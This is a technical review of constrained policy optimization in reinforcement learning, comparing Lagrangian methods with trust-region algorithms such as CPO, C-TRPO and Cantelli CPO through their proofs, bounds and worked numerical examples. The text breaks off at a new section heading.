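# Lagrangian and trust-region algorithms for constrained policy optimization: what is proved and what is measured

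## Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning in which the agent's actions also incur a cost, usually a count of unsafe events such as a robot touching an obstacle. The designer sets a limit on the expected cost, and the agent has to find the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit. Robotics is a common application, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also list driving, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models, where the aim is to prevent harmful output without losing helpfulness.

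Lagrangian algorithms learn a weight for the cost during training and subtract the weighted cost from the reward. Trust-region algorithms include the cost limit as a constraint in every policy update.

### Policies, returns and costs

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a cost. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. In the algorithms discussed here, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters. The return is the total reward of an episode, and J(π) is its expected value under π. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ below 1. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) adds up the rewards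 of a finite episode without discounting. The two conventions give different numbers, so a theorem about discounted cost does not strictly cover an experiment that reports the undiscounted sum.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function and a cost limit d to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. With J_C(π) for the expected total cost, the problem is:

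maximize J(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it meets all the limits. Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly if it is finite and its transition probabilities are known, but a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics meets neither condition. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) still treats a limit on expected discounted cost as the standard formulation.

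Without constraints, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a robot might have a fast route with a cost of 60 and a slow route with no cost, under an expected cost limit of 25. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, and always taking the slow route uses none of the allowed cost. The best policy takes the fast route with probability 5/12, which brings the expected cost to exactly 25.

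### Why a limit and not a penalty

Instead of setting a limit on cost, a designer can choose a weight by hand, subtract that weight times the cost from the reward, and run any standard algorithm. Ray and colleagues object that the designer cannot work out before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. The agent will be unsafe if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. They add that even a fixed weight that eventually leads to a safe policy does nothing to ensure safety during training. A limit also suits safety requirements because there is usually a level of cost below which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer.

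Roy and colleagues measured how much trial and error it takes to set the weights by hand. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced a feasible policy, and many also did well on the task. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that was both feasible and good. With all three, none of the 343 did. The grid was coarse, and a cleverer search would no doubt have found such a policy, but each combination took a full training run of three million steps.

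Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, argue that penalty weights cause trouble because a weight sets the rate of exchange between performance and the constrained quantity, and determines the level of that quantity only indirectly. They argue for constraints when requirements are not negotiable. When the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold, they say that a penalty describes the problem better than a limit does, and that moderate tuning of the penalty often gives acceptable results.

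Penalizing only the excess over the limit still involves guesswork. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer constrained algorithm, notes that a smooth penalty of this kind, such as the squared excess, generally matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient grows without bound. Large coefficients make the gradients noisier and can leave the agent overly cautious.

### Surrogates and trust regions

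Both families of algorithms improve a policy in small steps, and both depend on predicting how a new policy will do from data that the old one gathered. The basic quantity is the advantage A^π(s, a): the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, minus the expected return from following π straight away. An exact identity connects it to the change in return from π to a new policy π′:

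J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × the average of A^π(s, a), with states and actions drawn from π′.

The identity is of little direct use because the states that π′ would visit are unknown until someone runs it. The surrogate replaces them with the states that π visited and reweights each recorded action by the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s). It matches the true change to first order when the change of policy is very small, but it becomes less accurate for larger changes because the new policy visits states for which the old data are sparse or missing. Replacing reward advantages with cost advantages gives a surrogate that predicts the new policy's cost.

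Trust-region methods usually measure how far a new policy is from the current one with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over the states visited, is at most some small number δ.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO. It proved that a new policy's true return is at least the surrogate's estimate minus a coefficient times the largest KL divergence in any state, so maximizing this lower bound can never reduce the return. The coefficient is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage. At γ = 0.99 it is 39,600ε, which allows only tiny steps. The practical algorithm therefore replaces the penalty with a trust region that limits the average KL divergence,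 rather than the maximum, to δ, which was 0.01 in the locomotion experiments. It treats the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic near the current policy, finds a step by the conjugate gradient method, and shortens it by a line search if necessary. The theorem doesn't cover these changes, but they improved results in the experiments. TRPO learned to make a simulated hopper and a simulated walker move forward, while a variant with a fixed penalty coefficient learned neither gait.

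Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect using only gradients. The method, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), clips the probability ratio in the surrogate at 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is now a setting such as 0.2. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely adds nothing to the objective. The same applies to making an action with a negative advantage even less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%. This lets the algorithm take several passes of gradient steps over one batch of data. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the surrogate with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Clipping removes the incentive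 to change the policy further but doesn't prevent it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that PPO therefore has no formal trust region, though a more general theory does give it guarantees of improvement.

### A price for cost

Neither TRPO nor PPO takes any account of a cost limit. The standard device for adding one is the Lagrange multiplier λ, a price per unit of cost. It turns the constrained problem into a search for a policy π and a price λ ≥ 0 in the function

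L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

maximized over π and minimized over λ. When a policy is over the limit, raising λ drives L down without end, so no such policy can be the answer. When a policy is under the limit, the minimizing price is zero and L is just the return.

Suppose a number x, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressively a robot drives. The return is 40x − 20x², the cost is 60x, and the cost limit is 25. Without the limit, the best setting would be x = 1, with a return of 20 and a cost of 60. The limit restricts x to at most 25/60 = 5/12. Because return rises all the way to x = 1, the best feasible setting is x = 5/12, where the return is about 13.2.

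A penalty on cost can produce the same answer as the limit. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the robot maximizes 40x − 20x² − 60λx. Setting the slope, 40 − 40x − 60λ, to zero gives x = 1 − 1.5λ and a cost of 60 − 90λ. The cost equals the limit of 25 at λ* = 35/90 = 7/18, or about 0.39.

| Price λ | Best setting x | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 42 | 18.2 |
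| 7/18 ≈ 0.39 | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 | 25 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

λ* is also what the limit costs at the margin: loosening it from 25 to 26 adds about 0.38 to the best return. A designer who sets the penalty by hand is in effect guessing λ*, which depends on the return curve as well as on the limit. A guess of 0.2 leaves the robot 17 units over, and a guess of 0.5 gives up a third of the attainable return.

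The dial is an easy case because its return is concave and its cost is linear. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems like this one, the constrained optimum also solves the penalized problem when the penalty weight equals the multiplier. They then give a non-convex problem in which every weight below 1 leads to a solution that ignores the constraint, and every weight above 1 leads to one that sacrifices the objective entirely. Neural-network policies are rarely convex in their parameters. Updating the multiplier during training can sometimes converge to a solution that no fixed weight reaches, but it may also oscillate.

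PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian run PPO and TRPO on reward minus a multiplier λ times cost, raising λ while cost is over the limit and lowering it while cost is under. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, using a surrogate for the cost inside the trust region.

### What "satisfies the constraint" can mean

The weakest of three common readings of the cost limit applies it only to the policy that training produces at the end and ignores costs incurred during learning. Many proofs for primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ, use this reading. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observe that earlier performance bounds for these methods let slack in one round offset a violation in another. Under a limit of 25, a policy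 that costs 40 followed by one that costs 10 would count as no violation, because the average is 25. Such a bound guarantees safety only for the final mixture of the training policies.

A stricter reading of the cost limit requires every policy during training to satisfy it, which matters when the agent learns on a real machine. CPO is designed to meet this requirement. Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, the total cost of a training run divided by the number of steps. They concede that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

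Both readings are about averages over episodes. The remaining reading requires every episode to stay within the limit, and a policy can be feasible in the CMDP sense but fail this requirement badly. The robot that drives fast with probability 5/12 has an expected cost of exactly 25, but about 42% of its episodes cost 60. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue that averages are the wrong standard for landing a plane or keeping a car in its lane. They add the cost budget still left to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down. Their requirement applies to the learned policy's episodes, so it does not by itself make training safe.

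A very small limit on expected cost does bound the risk in a single episode. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.01 on that number keeps the probability at or below 1%. A limit of 25 gives no such information, because a probability is never above 1. Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter readings of the limit also tend to reduce reward, so they leave the choice to the application.

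CPO and the Lagrangian methods both constrain expected cost, but their proofs cover different stretches of training. For CPO, Achiam and colleagues bound how far a policy can exceed the limit after any single update. Their theorem assumes that the update is solved exactly, but the algorithm used in practice only approximates the solution. Wachi and colleagues credit neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian with a safety guarantee in their table of methods, and Mestres and colleagues write that both CPO and primal-dual methods generally fail to guarantee feasibility throughout learning. CPO still has the stronger claim in theory, but Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that it did poorly against the Lagrangian methods on simulated robots.

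## What has been proved about constrained policy optimization

The theoretical case for CPO rests on an inequality that bounds the error of a surrogate. Achiam and colleagues first used it to define an update that never breaks the cost limit. They then made two changes, each of which reduced what the proof covers. Because the original update takes very small steps, they replaced it with a trust-region update that can exceed the limit by a bounded amount. They then approximated the trust-region update to make it practical to compute.

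### How far a surrogate can be wrong

In their proof for TRPO, Schulman and colleagues note that the surrogate objective accounts for the first action on which the current policy π and the new policy π′ disagree, but not for the effect of later disagreements.

Suppose a robot passes a balcony door once per episode. Under its current policy, it opens the door one time in a thousand and steps off the edge on one in a thousand visits to the balcony, so it falls in one episode in a million. A new policy raises both probabilities to one in ten, so the robot falls in one episode in a hundred. The surrogate estimate of the new risk is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the true figure. It is too low because it includes the effect of opening the door more often with the old behaviour on the balcony, and the effect of stepping off more often with the old number of visits, but leaves out the combined effect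 of the two changes.

A trust region doesn't always exclude such a change. The KL divergence at the door is about 0.37, far above the usual limit of 0.01. But if the door is one of a hundred states the robot passes through, and the policies agree in the others, the average divergence is below 0.004, which is within the limit.

To bound the error, Achiam and colleagues start from the exact identity for the difference between two policies. Let f(s) be the average cost advantage, in state s, of the actions that π′ takes, and let ρ_π(s) be the discounted share of time that π spends in s. Then

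J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ ρ_π′(s) f(s), summed over all states.

Replacing ρ_π′ with ρ_π turns the right-hand side into the surrogate's prediction. If ε is the largest value of |f(s)| over all states, this replacement changes the sum by at most ε × Σ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)|.

The remaining task is to limit the shift in visited states. The total variation divergence in a state, TV(s), is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Each disagreement sends some probability to different next states, and with discounting the effect lasts for roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. Achiam and colleagues prove that

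Σ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) × the average of TV(s) over the states that π visits.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, connects this to the KL divergence: the average of TV(s) is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. Together, these steps give

|J_C(π′) − surrogate cost of π′| ≤ √2·γ·ε/(1−γ)² × √(average KL divergence).

One factor of 1/(1−γ) converts a per-step average into a total, and the other arises because each disagreement between the policies affects later steps. The same inequality holds for the return, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages.

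Unlike the TRPO theorem, this inequality uses the average KL divergence, so it applies to the trust region that people use in practice. The new ε is also smaller than TRPO's because it averages over the actions that π′ takes, and it falls to zero as π′ approaches π. Achiam and colleagues write out the proof for finite sets of states and actions, although their robots have continuous ones. Schulman and colleagues say that extending their own theorem to continuous sets is a straightforward matter of replacing sums with integrals.

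### An update that never breaks the limit

The inequality suggests a cautious way to choose the next policy. Instead of requiring the surrogate cost to stay within d, require the surrogate cost plus its largest possible error to stay within d:

J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) × (average cost advantage of π) + β·√(average KL divergence) ≤ d,

where π_k is the current policy, π is a candidate for the next one, and β = √2·γ·ε/(1−γ)². The objective has a similar deduction, so the update maximizes a lower bound on the improvement in return. The left-hand side is never less than the candidate's true cost, so any policy that passes the test is feasible. If π_k is feasible, keeping it passes too, because its KL divergence from itself is zero. Starting from a feasible policy, then, every later policy is feasible and the return never falls.

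At γ = 0.99, β is about 14,000ε. Suppose the current policy is 5 units of cost under the limit and ε is 1. An update that the surrogate predicts will leave cost unchanged may then have an average KL divergence of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 80,000 times smaller than a trust region of 0.01 allows. The algorithm must also choose β before it computes the new policy, on which ε depends. If each time step costs at most 1, a value of ε that is safe for every candidate policy could be as high as 100.

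Such a coefficient may rule out every step. For short steps, the deduction and the predicted gain both grow in proportion to the length of the step. If the deduction grows faster in every direction, the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged, which satisfies the guarantee but means the agent does not learn.

### The trust-region update and its guarantee

CPO drops both deductions and limits the KL divergence directly. Each update solves the following problem:

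maximize the average reward advantage of π over the states that π_k visits,

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) × (average cost advantage of π) ≤ d,

and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ.

The surrogate cost of the new policy is now at most d, and the inequality limits how much higher the true cost can be. This gives CPO's guarantee:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value.

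With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is 0.141 and (1−γ)² is 0.0001, so the allowed excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. With a limit of 25, the guarantee therefore excludes no policy unless 1,400ε is below 75, so ε must be below about 0.054. This is hard to satisfy because ε refers to the worst state. If a wrong action adds ten units of discounted cost, ε exceeds 0.054 when that action becomes just over half a percentage point more likely in a single state.

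The guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. The table keeps δ at 0.01 and sets the limit at a quarter of the largest possible cost.

| γ | Largest possible cost | Allowed excess | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7ε | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε | 0.054 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,600ε | 0.027 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000ε | 0.0053 |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. If 1−γ halves, δ must shrink by a factor of about sixteen to keep the coefficient of ε constant.

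Whatever these numbers are, the excess in the bound is measured from the limit d rather than from the current policy's cost, so the permitted violation does not build up from one update to the next. The bound holds even if the current policy is infeasible, as long as some policy in the trust region has a surrogate cost within the limit.

Achiam and colleagues also prove that if the current policy is feasible, one update can lower the return by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)², where ε now refers to reward advantages. Keeping a feasible policy is always an option and has a predicted gain of zero, so the best candidate's predicted gain can't be negative. If the current policy is over the cost limit, the constraint excludes it, and CPO may have to give up return to bring the cost down.

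Some applications need a limit on average cost per step over an indefinitely long run, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. CPO's bound then becomes infinite. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) gives a different bound for this setting: the surrogate's error is at most 2σ*ε times the average total variation. The factor σ* depends on the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which determine how quickly the environment's state stops depending on where it started. An eigenvalue of 0.99 contributes a factor of 10, and one of 0.75 a factor of 2. This bound stays finite without discounting, but σ* is the worst case over all policies, and calculating it requires the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

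### The algorithm as run

A neural-network policy has too many parameters for CPO to solve the trust-region problem exactly. The algorithm begins each update by running the current policy and collecting a batch of data, 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the original experiments. From the batch it estimates four quantities:

- g, the gradient of the reward surrogate;
- b, the gradient of the cost surrogate;
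- H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence;
- c, the current policy's cost minus the limit.

The proof assumes exact advantages and an exact value for the current cost, so it no longer applies when these are estimated from samples. For a simulated humanoid, Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 steps and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so a batch could contain as few as 50 episodes. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 20, the mean estimated from 50 episodes would typically be off by almost 3, when the limit was 10. The advantages are even less certain. The algorithm estimates them by combining recorded costs with a neural network's predictions of future cost. On the more complex robots, giving full weight to the recorded costs greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps, so Achiam and colleagues relied more on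 the predictions.

CPO then treats the surrogates as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. With x for the change in the policy's parameters, the problem becomes:

maximize gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The guarantee is for a solution of the original problem, and a solution of this one may violate the original constraints. Its advantage is that it is convex and has a simple dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are the multipliers. With one cost there are just two of them: η for the trust region and λ for the cost limit. The best step is

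x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb).

This is the direction TRPO would take if its objective were reward minus λ times cost. Lagrangian TRPO takes a step of the same form, but with a λ carried over from earlier updates.

For a single cost, Achiam and colleagues give the multipliers in closed form. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, an active cost limit gives

η = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and λ = (r + ηc)/s.

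If c²/s is greater than 2δ, either every step in the trust region satisfies the linear cost constraint, and λ is zero, or no step satisfies it.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.01, g = (30, 40) and b = (0, 50). The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.141. The first parameter affects only the return, and increasing the second raises both return and cost. With a cost limit of 25, the update depends on the current cost as follows.

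| Current cost | λ | Step x | Predicted change in return | Predicted new cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | (0.085, 0.113) | +7.1 | 22.7 |
| 22 | 0.52 | (0.128, 0.060) | +6.2 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.80 | (0.141, 0) | +4.2 | 25 |
| 30 | 1.40 | (0.100, −0.100) | −1.0 | 25 |
| 33 | none: recovery step | (0, −0.141) | −5.7 | 25.9 |

The multiplier λ adjusts to the current cost within a single update. The limit does not affect the step at a cost of 17, but at a cost of 30 the update must reduce the return somewhat to bring the cost back within the limit.

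In a real network with thousands of parameters, H has millions of entries and would take too long to invert. CPO, like TRPO, uses the conjugate gradient method instead, here to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, which adds another error that the proof doesn't cover. A line search then shortens the step until the batch estimates of surrogate cost and KL divergence satisfy the trust-region problem's constraints. This corrects some of the error from the linear and quadratic approximations. But the line search uses the old policy's data, so it can't detect costs that the surrogate misses, such as the falls from the balcony. It may also fail to find an acceptable step. In the later account of ACPO in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the algorithm leaves the policy unchanged after a fixed number of failed attempts.

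When no step in the trust region satisfies the linear cost constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b.

The recovery step lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows, and a line search follows as before. The bound relative to d does not cover recovery steps, because it assumes that some policy in the trust region has a surrogate cost within the limit. In the example, the predicted cost after recovery is still 25.9, and a policy further over the limit would need several recovery steps.

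Achiam and colleagues knew that these approximations would cause violations, so they added a safety margin through cost shaping. They trained a network to predict the probability of the agent entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, and added this probability to the cost. Since the probability is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost within d also keeps the original cost within d. The added term also gives the agent some warning before an unsafe event, which a cost of 0 or 1 does not. In their experiments, shaping brought the true cost closer to satisfying the constraint, but no theorem shows that the margin is large enough to offset the errors.

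### A trust region that contains only feasible policies

As the first row of the table shows, CPO takes no account of cost until the limit cuts into the trust region. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this late reaction, together with noisy cost estimates, makes CPO oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, has no separate cost constraint. It changes the measure of distance between policies instead:

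distance = average KL divergence + β × barrier term.

The designer now chooses the coefficient β. In the exact version, the barrier term grows without bound as the new policy's cost approaches the limit, so every policy at a finite distance is feasible. An agent that starts with a feasible policy therefore never leaves the feasible set.

Nobody can run this exact update because it requires the true cost of every candidate policy. C-TRPO instead uses the surrogate cost in the barrier term and, like TRPO, a quadratic approximation of the distance. With the barrier function that Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, the approximation adds (β/m)bbᵀ to the matrix H, where m is the margin between the current cost and the limit. The predicted cost can therefore change by at most √(2δm/β) in one update.

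Milosevic and colleagues multiply all costs by 1−γ, so at γ = 0.99 a margin of 5 units becomes 0.05. With their setting of β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the predicted cost can rise by at most 3.2 units in the original scale when the margin is 5, and by at most 6.3 when it is 20. The quadratic region lets the predicted cost fall by no more than it can rise, so near the limit the policy tends to move alongside the limit. When the margin is under 2 units, the largest permitted rise is greater than the margin, and C-TRPO depends on its line search to reject steps whose surrogate cost is over the limit.

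The update built on the surrogate has a bound of the same form as CPO's, except that a smaller number replaces δ because the barrier term uses up part of the permitted distance. As β goes to zero, the update becomes CPO's. The published bound contains 1/(1−γ) where CPO's contains 1/(1−γ)², but only because the costs are rescaled, so this is not an improvement. The bound still allows violations because the surrogate can underestimate the cost.

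Milosevic and colleagues prove much more about an idealized process with infinitely small steps and exact gradients. The process never leaves the feasible set and converges to the best feasible policy. If several policies are equally good, it converges to the one closest to the starting policy in the new distance. The theorem applies to finite sets of states and actions and to parameters that can represent every possible policy, such as a table with separate action preferences for each state. A modest neural network controlling a robot with continuous joint angles does not meet these conditions. It is also trained on finite data, and Milosevic and colleagues leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

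Because the policy may leave the feasible set in practice, C-TRPO also has a recovery step that minimizes cost and ignores reward until the cost is well below the limit. The experiments set this threshold at 80% of the limit, so if the limit is 25, a policy that exceeds it must reach a cost of 20 before C-TRPO optimizes reward again. In the C-TRPO paper's own benchmark, C-TRPO accumulated less constraint violation than CPO during training, even without the 80% rule.

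### Limiting the chance of a costly episode

CPO and C-TRPO constrain only the average cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO to keep the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d below a limit p. Standard CPO could use the same limit if each episode were given a cost of 1 when its original cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise, but the estimated gradient of this new cost would depend entirely on the episodes that exceed d. With p at 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two of these.

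Cantelli CPO uses the mean and the variance of the cost instead, to which every episode with a nonzero cost contributes. Cantelli's inequality states that a quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting t = d − μ and requiring the result to be at most p gives the condition

d − μ ≥ σ√(1/p − 1).

For p = 2%, the mean has to be seven standard deviations below the limit. This condition is sufficient for any distribution of costs, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter, but it can be very conservative. With a limit of 25, the robot that chose between a fast route with a cost of 60 and a slow route with no cost could meet a 2% requirement by taking the fast route in 2% of episodes. Cantelli's condition permits the fast route in only about 0.35% of episodes.

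Trust-region surrogates work for sums of costs over steps, but a variance isn't such a sum. Tangri and Calliess solve most of this problem by adding the cost so far, y, to the state. Ignoring discounting, the square of an episode's total cost equals the sum of c² + 2yc over its steps, where c here is the cost of a single step. For example, three unsafe steps with a cost of 1 each contribute 1, 3 and 5, totaling 9, or 3². The expected squared cost then has a surrogate like any other cost. The variance also includes the square of the mean, which still doesn't fit this form, so they square the surrogate for the mean and bound the error separately.

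Each update maximizes the reward surrogate subject to surrogate versions of two conditions, B ≤ 0 and μ ≤ d, where

B = (1/p − 1)σ² − (d − μ)².

For the mean cost, Tangri and Calliess obtain the same guarantee as CPO, that μ exceeds d by at most Kα, where K = √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ)² and α is the largest expected cost advantage. For B, the permitted violation is K times a sum whose terms include 2dα and (2α/p) × (|μ| + α/(1−γ)), where μ is here the current policy's mean. The bound is already weak, and dividing by a small p weakens it further. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, d = 25, p = 2%, a current mean of 20 and an α of only 0.01, these two terms alone allow B to reach about 30,000. If the new policy's mean is also 20, this B corresponds to a variance of about 615, for which Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a costly episode to 96% rather than the target of 2%.

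If no step satisfies both conditions, Cantelli CPO first tries to reduce B while keeping the surrogate mean within the limit. If no step can keep the mean within the limit, it minimizes the mean. Tangri and Calliess state that none of these updates guarantees the required probability, and that their theorem, like CPO's, leaves out the errors in estimating advantages and costs.

The experiments used undiscounted costs (γ = 1), which makes K infinite, so the theorem places no limit on violations in the reported runs. The method still met the 2% requirement in 82 of 90 runs on three simulated tasks, though usually with considerably less reward. On two of the tasks, all 60 runs ended with B above zero, which violates the condition the algorithm is meant to enforce. Even so, 56 of those runs kept costly episodes at or below 2%, because Cantelli's inequality was loose enough on those tasks to offset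 the errors.

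## What has been proved about Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier λ from one update to the next, whereas CPO solves for it at every update. Most of the theory is about whether this simpler process converges to the best feasible policy.

### The two algorithms

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian repeat the same five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
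2. Fit two neural networks, one that predicts future reward from each state and one that predicts future cost, and use them to estimate the reward advantage A_r and the cost advantage A_c of each recorded action.
3. Combine the two into a single advantage, (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).
4. Update the policy with PPO or TRPO, using the combined advantage in place of the usual one.
5. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)), where η is now the step size for λ.

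Ray and colleagues describe the procedure as gradient ascent on the policy and gradient descent on λ. The derivative of L(π, λ) with respect to λ is d − J_C(π), so a descent step raises λ in proportion to the excess cost.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the measured cost is 40, the limit is 25 and η is 0.035. The new λ is 0.5 + 0.035 × 15 = 1.025. With the old λ, an action with a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 4 had a combined advantage of (3 − 2)/1.5 = 0.67, so the policy was learning to take it more often. With the new λ, its combined advantage is (3 − 4.1)/2.025 = −0.54, so the policy learns to avoid it. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weights on the reward and cost advantages summing to one, so a large λ does not inflate the gradient. The division does not change the step in TRPO-Lagrangian, because the trust region sets the step's length.

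The five steps don't guarantee that λ and the policy converge, but if they do, the policy must be feasible, because any remaining constraint violation would keep increasing λ.

TRPO-Lagrangian keeps TRPO's trust region and line search, so it differs from CPO mainly in how it sets λ. In the earlier example with two parameters, g = (30, 40), b = (0, 50) and a current cost of 30, CPO computed λ = 1.40 and brought the predicted cost back to 25 in one update. TRPO-Lagrangian uses the current λ. If that is 0.5, its step is (0.126, 0.063), which raises the predicted cost to 33.2. If the gradients stay the same and η is 0.035, the cost peaks at 34.6 after two updates and drops below the limit at the fifth. It then keeps falling to about 6 before rising again, because the earlier violations have left λ high. PID control, a later change to the rule for λ, is meant to damp these swings.

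### The duality gap

A multiplier λ ≥ 0 can replace a constraint only if some value of λ leads to the best feasible return. For each λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies π. D(λ) is never below the best feasible return, because L(π, λ) is at least the return of π whenever π is feasible. The minimum of D(λ) over λ is therefore the tightest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best feasible return.

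In the earlier example of a robot with a fast and a slow route, suppose that the returns are 20 and 8. The best policy under the limit of 25, which drives fast with probability 5/12, then has an expected return of 13. At a price of λ, the fast route, with its cost of 60, is worth 20 − 60λ and the slow route 8, so

D(λ) = max(20 − 60λ, 8) + 25λ.

This is lowest at λ = 0.2, where it equals 13, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to take the same route every time, the best feasible return would be 8 and the gap would be 5.

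Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero in any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). Return and cost are not concave functions of the policy, so the proof works with the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are linear in these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are exactly their average. For example, if one policy has a cost of 10 and another has a cost of 40, there is a policy with a cost of 25 and the average of their returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard theorem then gives a zero gap.

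A neural network may be unable to represent that third policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss for networks that can come within ε of any policy in every state, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The bound is proportional to ε, and they describe the loss as almost nothing. But small errors accumulate over an episode, so their bound allows the shares of time to differ by up to ε/(1−γ) in total. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows a difference of 1, which is half the largest possible difference.

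They also concede that the usual policy network cannot approximate every policy, because it outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. When such a network controls a steering angle, it can't split its probability between a left fork and a right fork. If it centers the distribution between them with a large variance, the car often drives into whatever separates the two roads.

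Their experiment shows both effects on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With one policy gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. When the policy had to treat neighbouring squares alike, the gap widened, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

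The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. A designer who trains in a simulator may want the limit to hold for every transition probability in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where this requirement produces a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

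### Moving the price slowly

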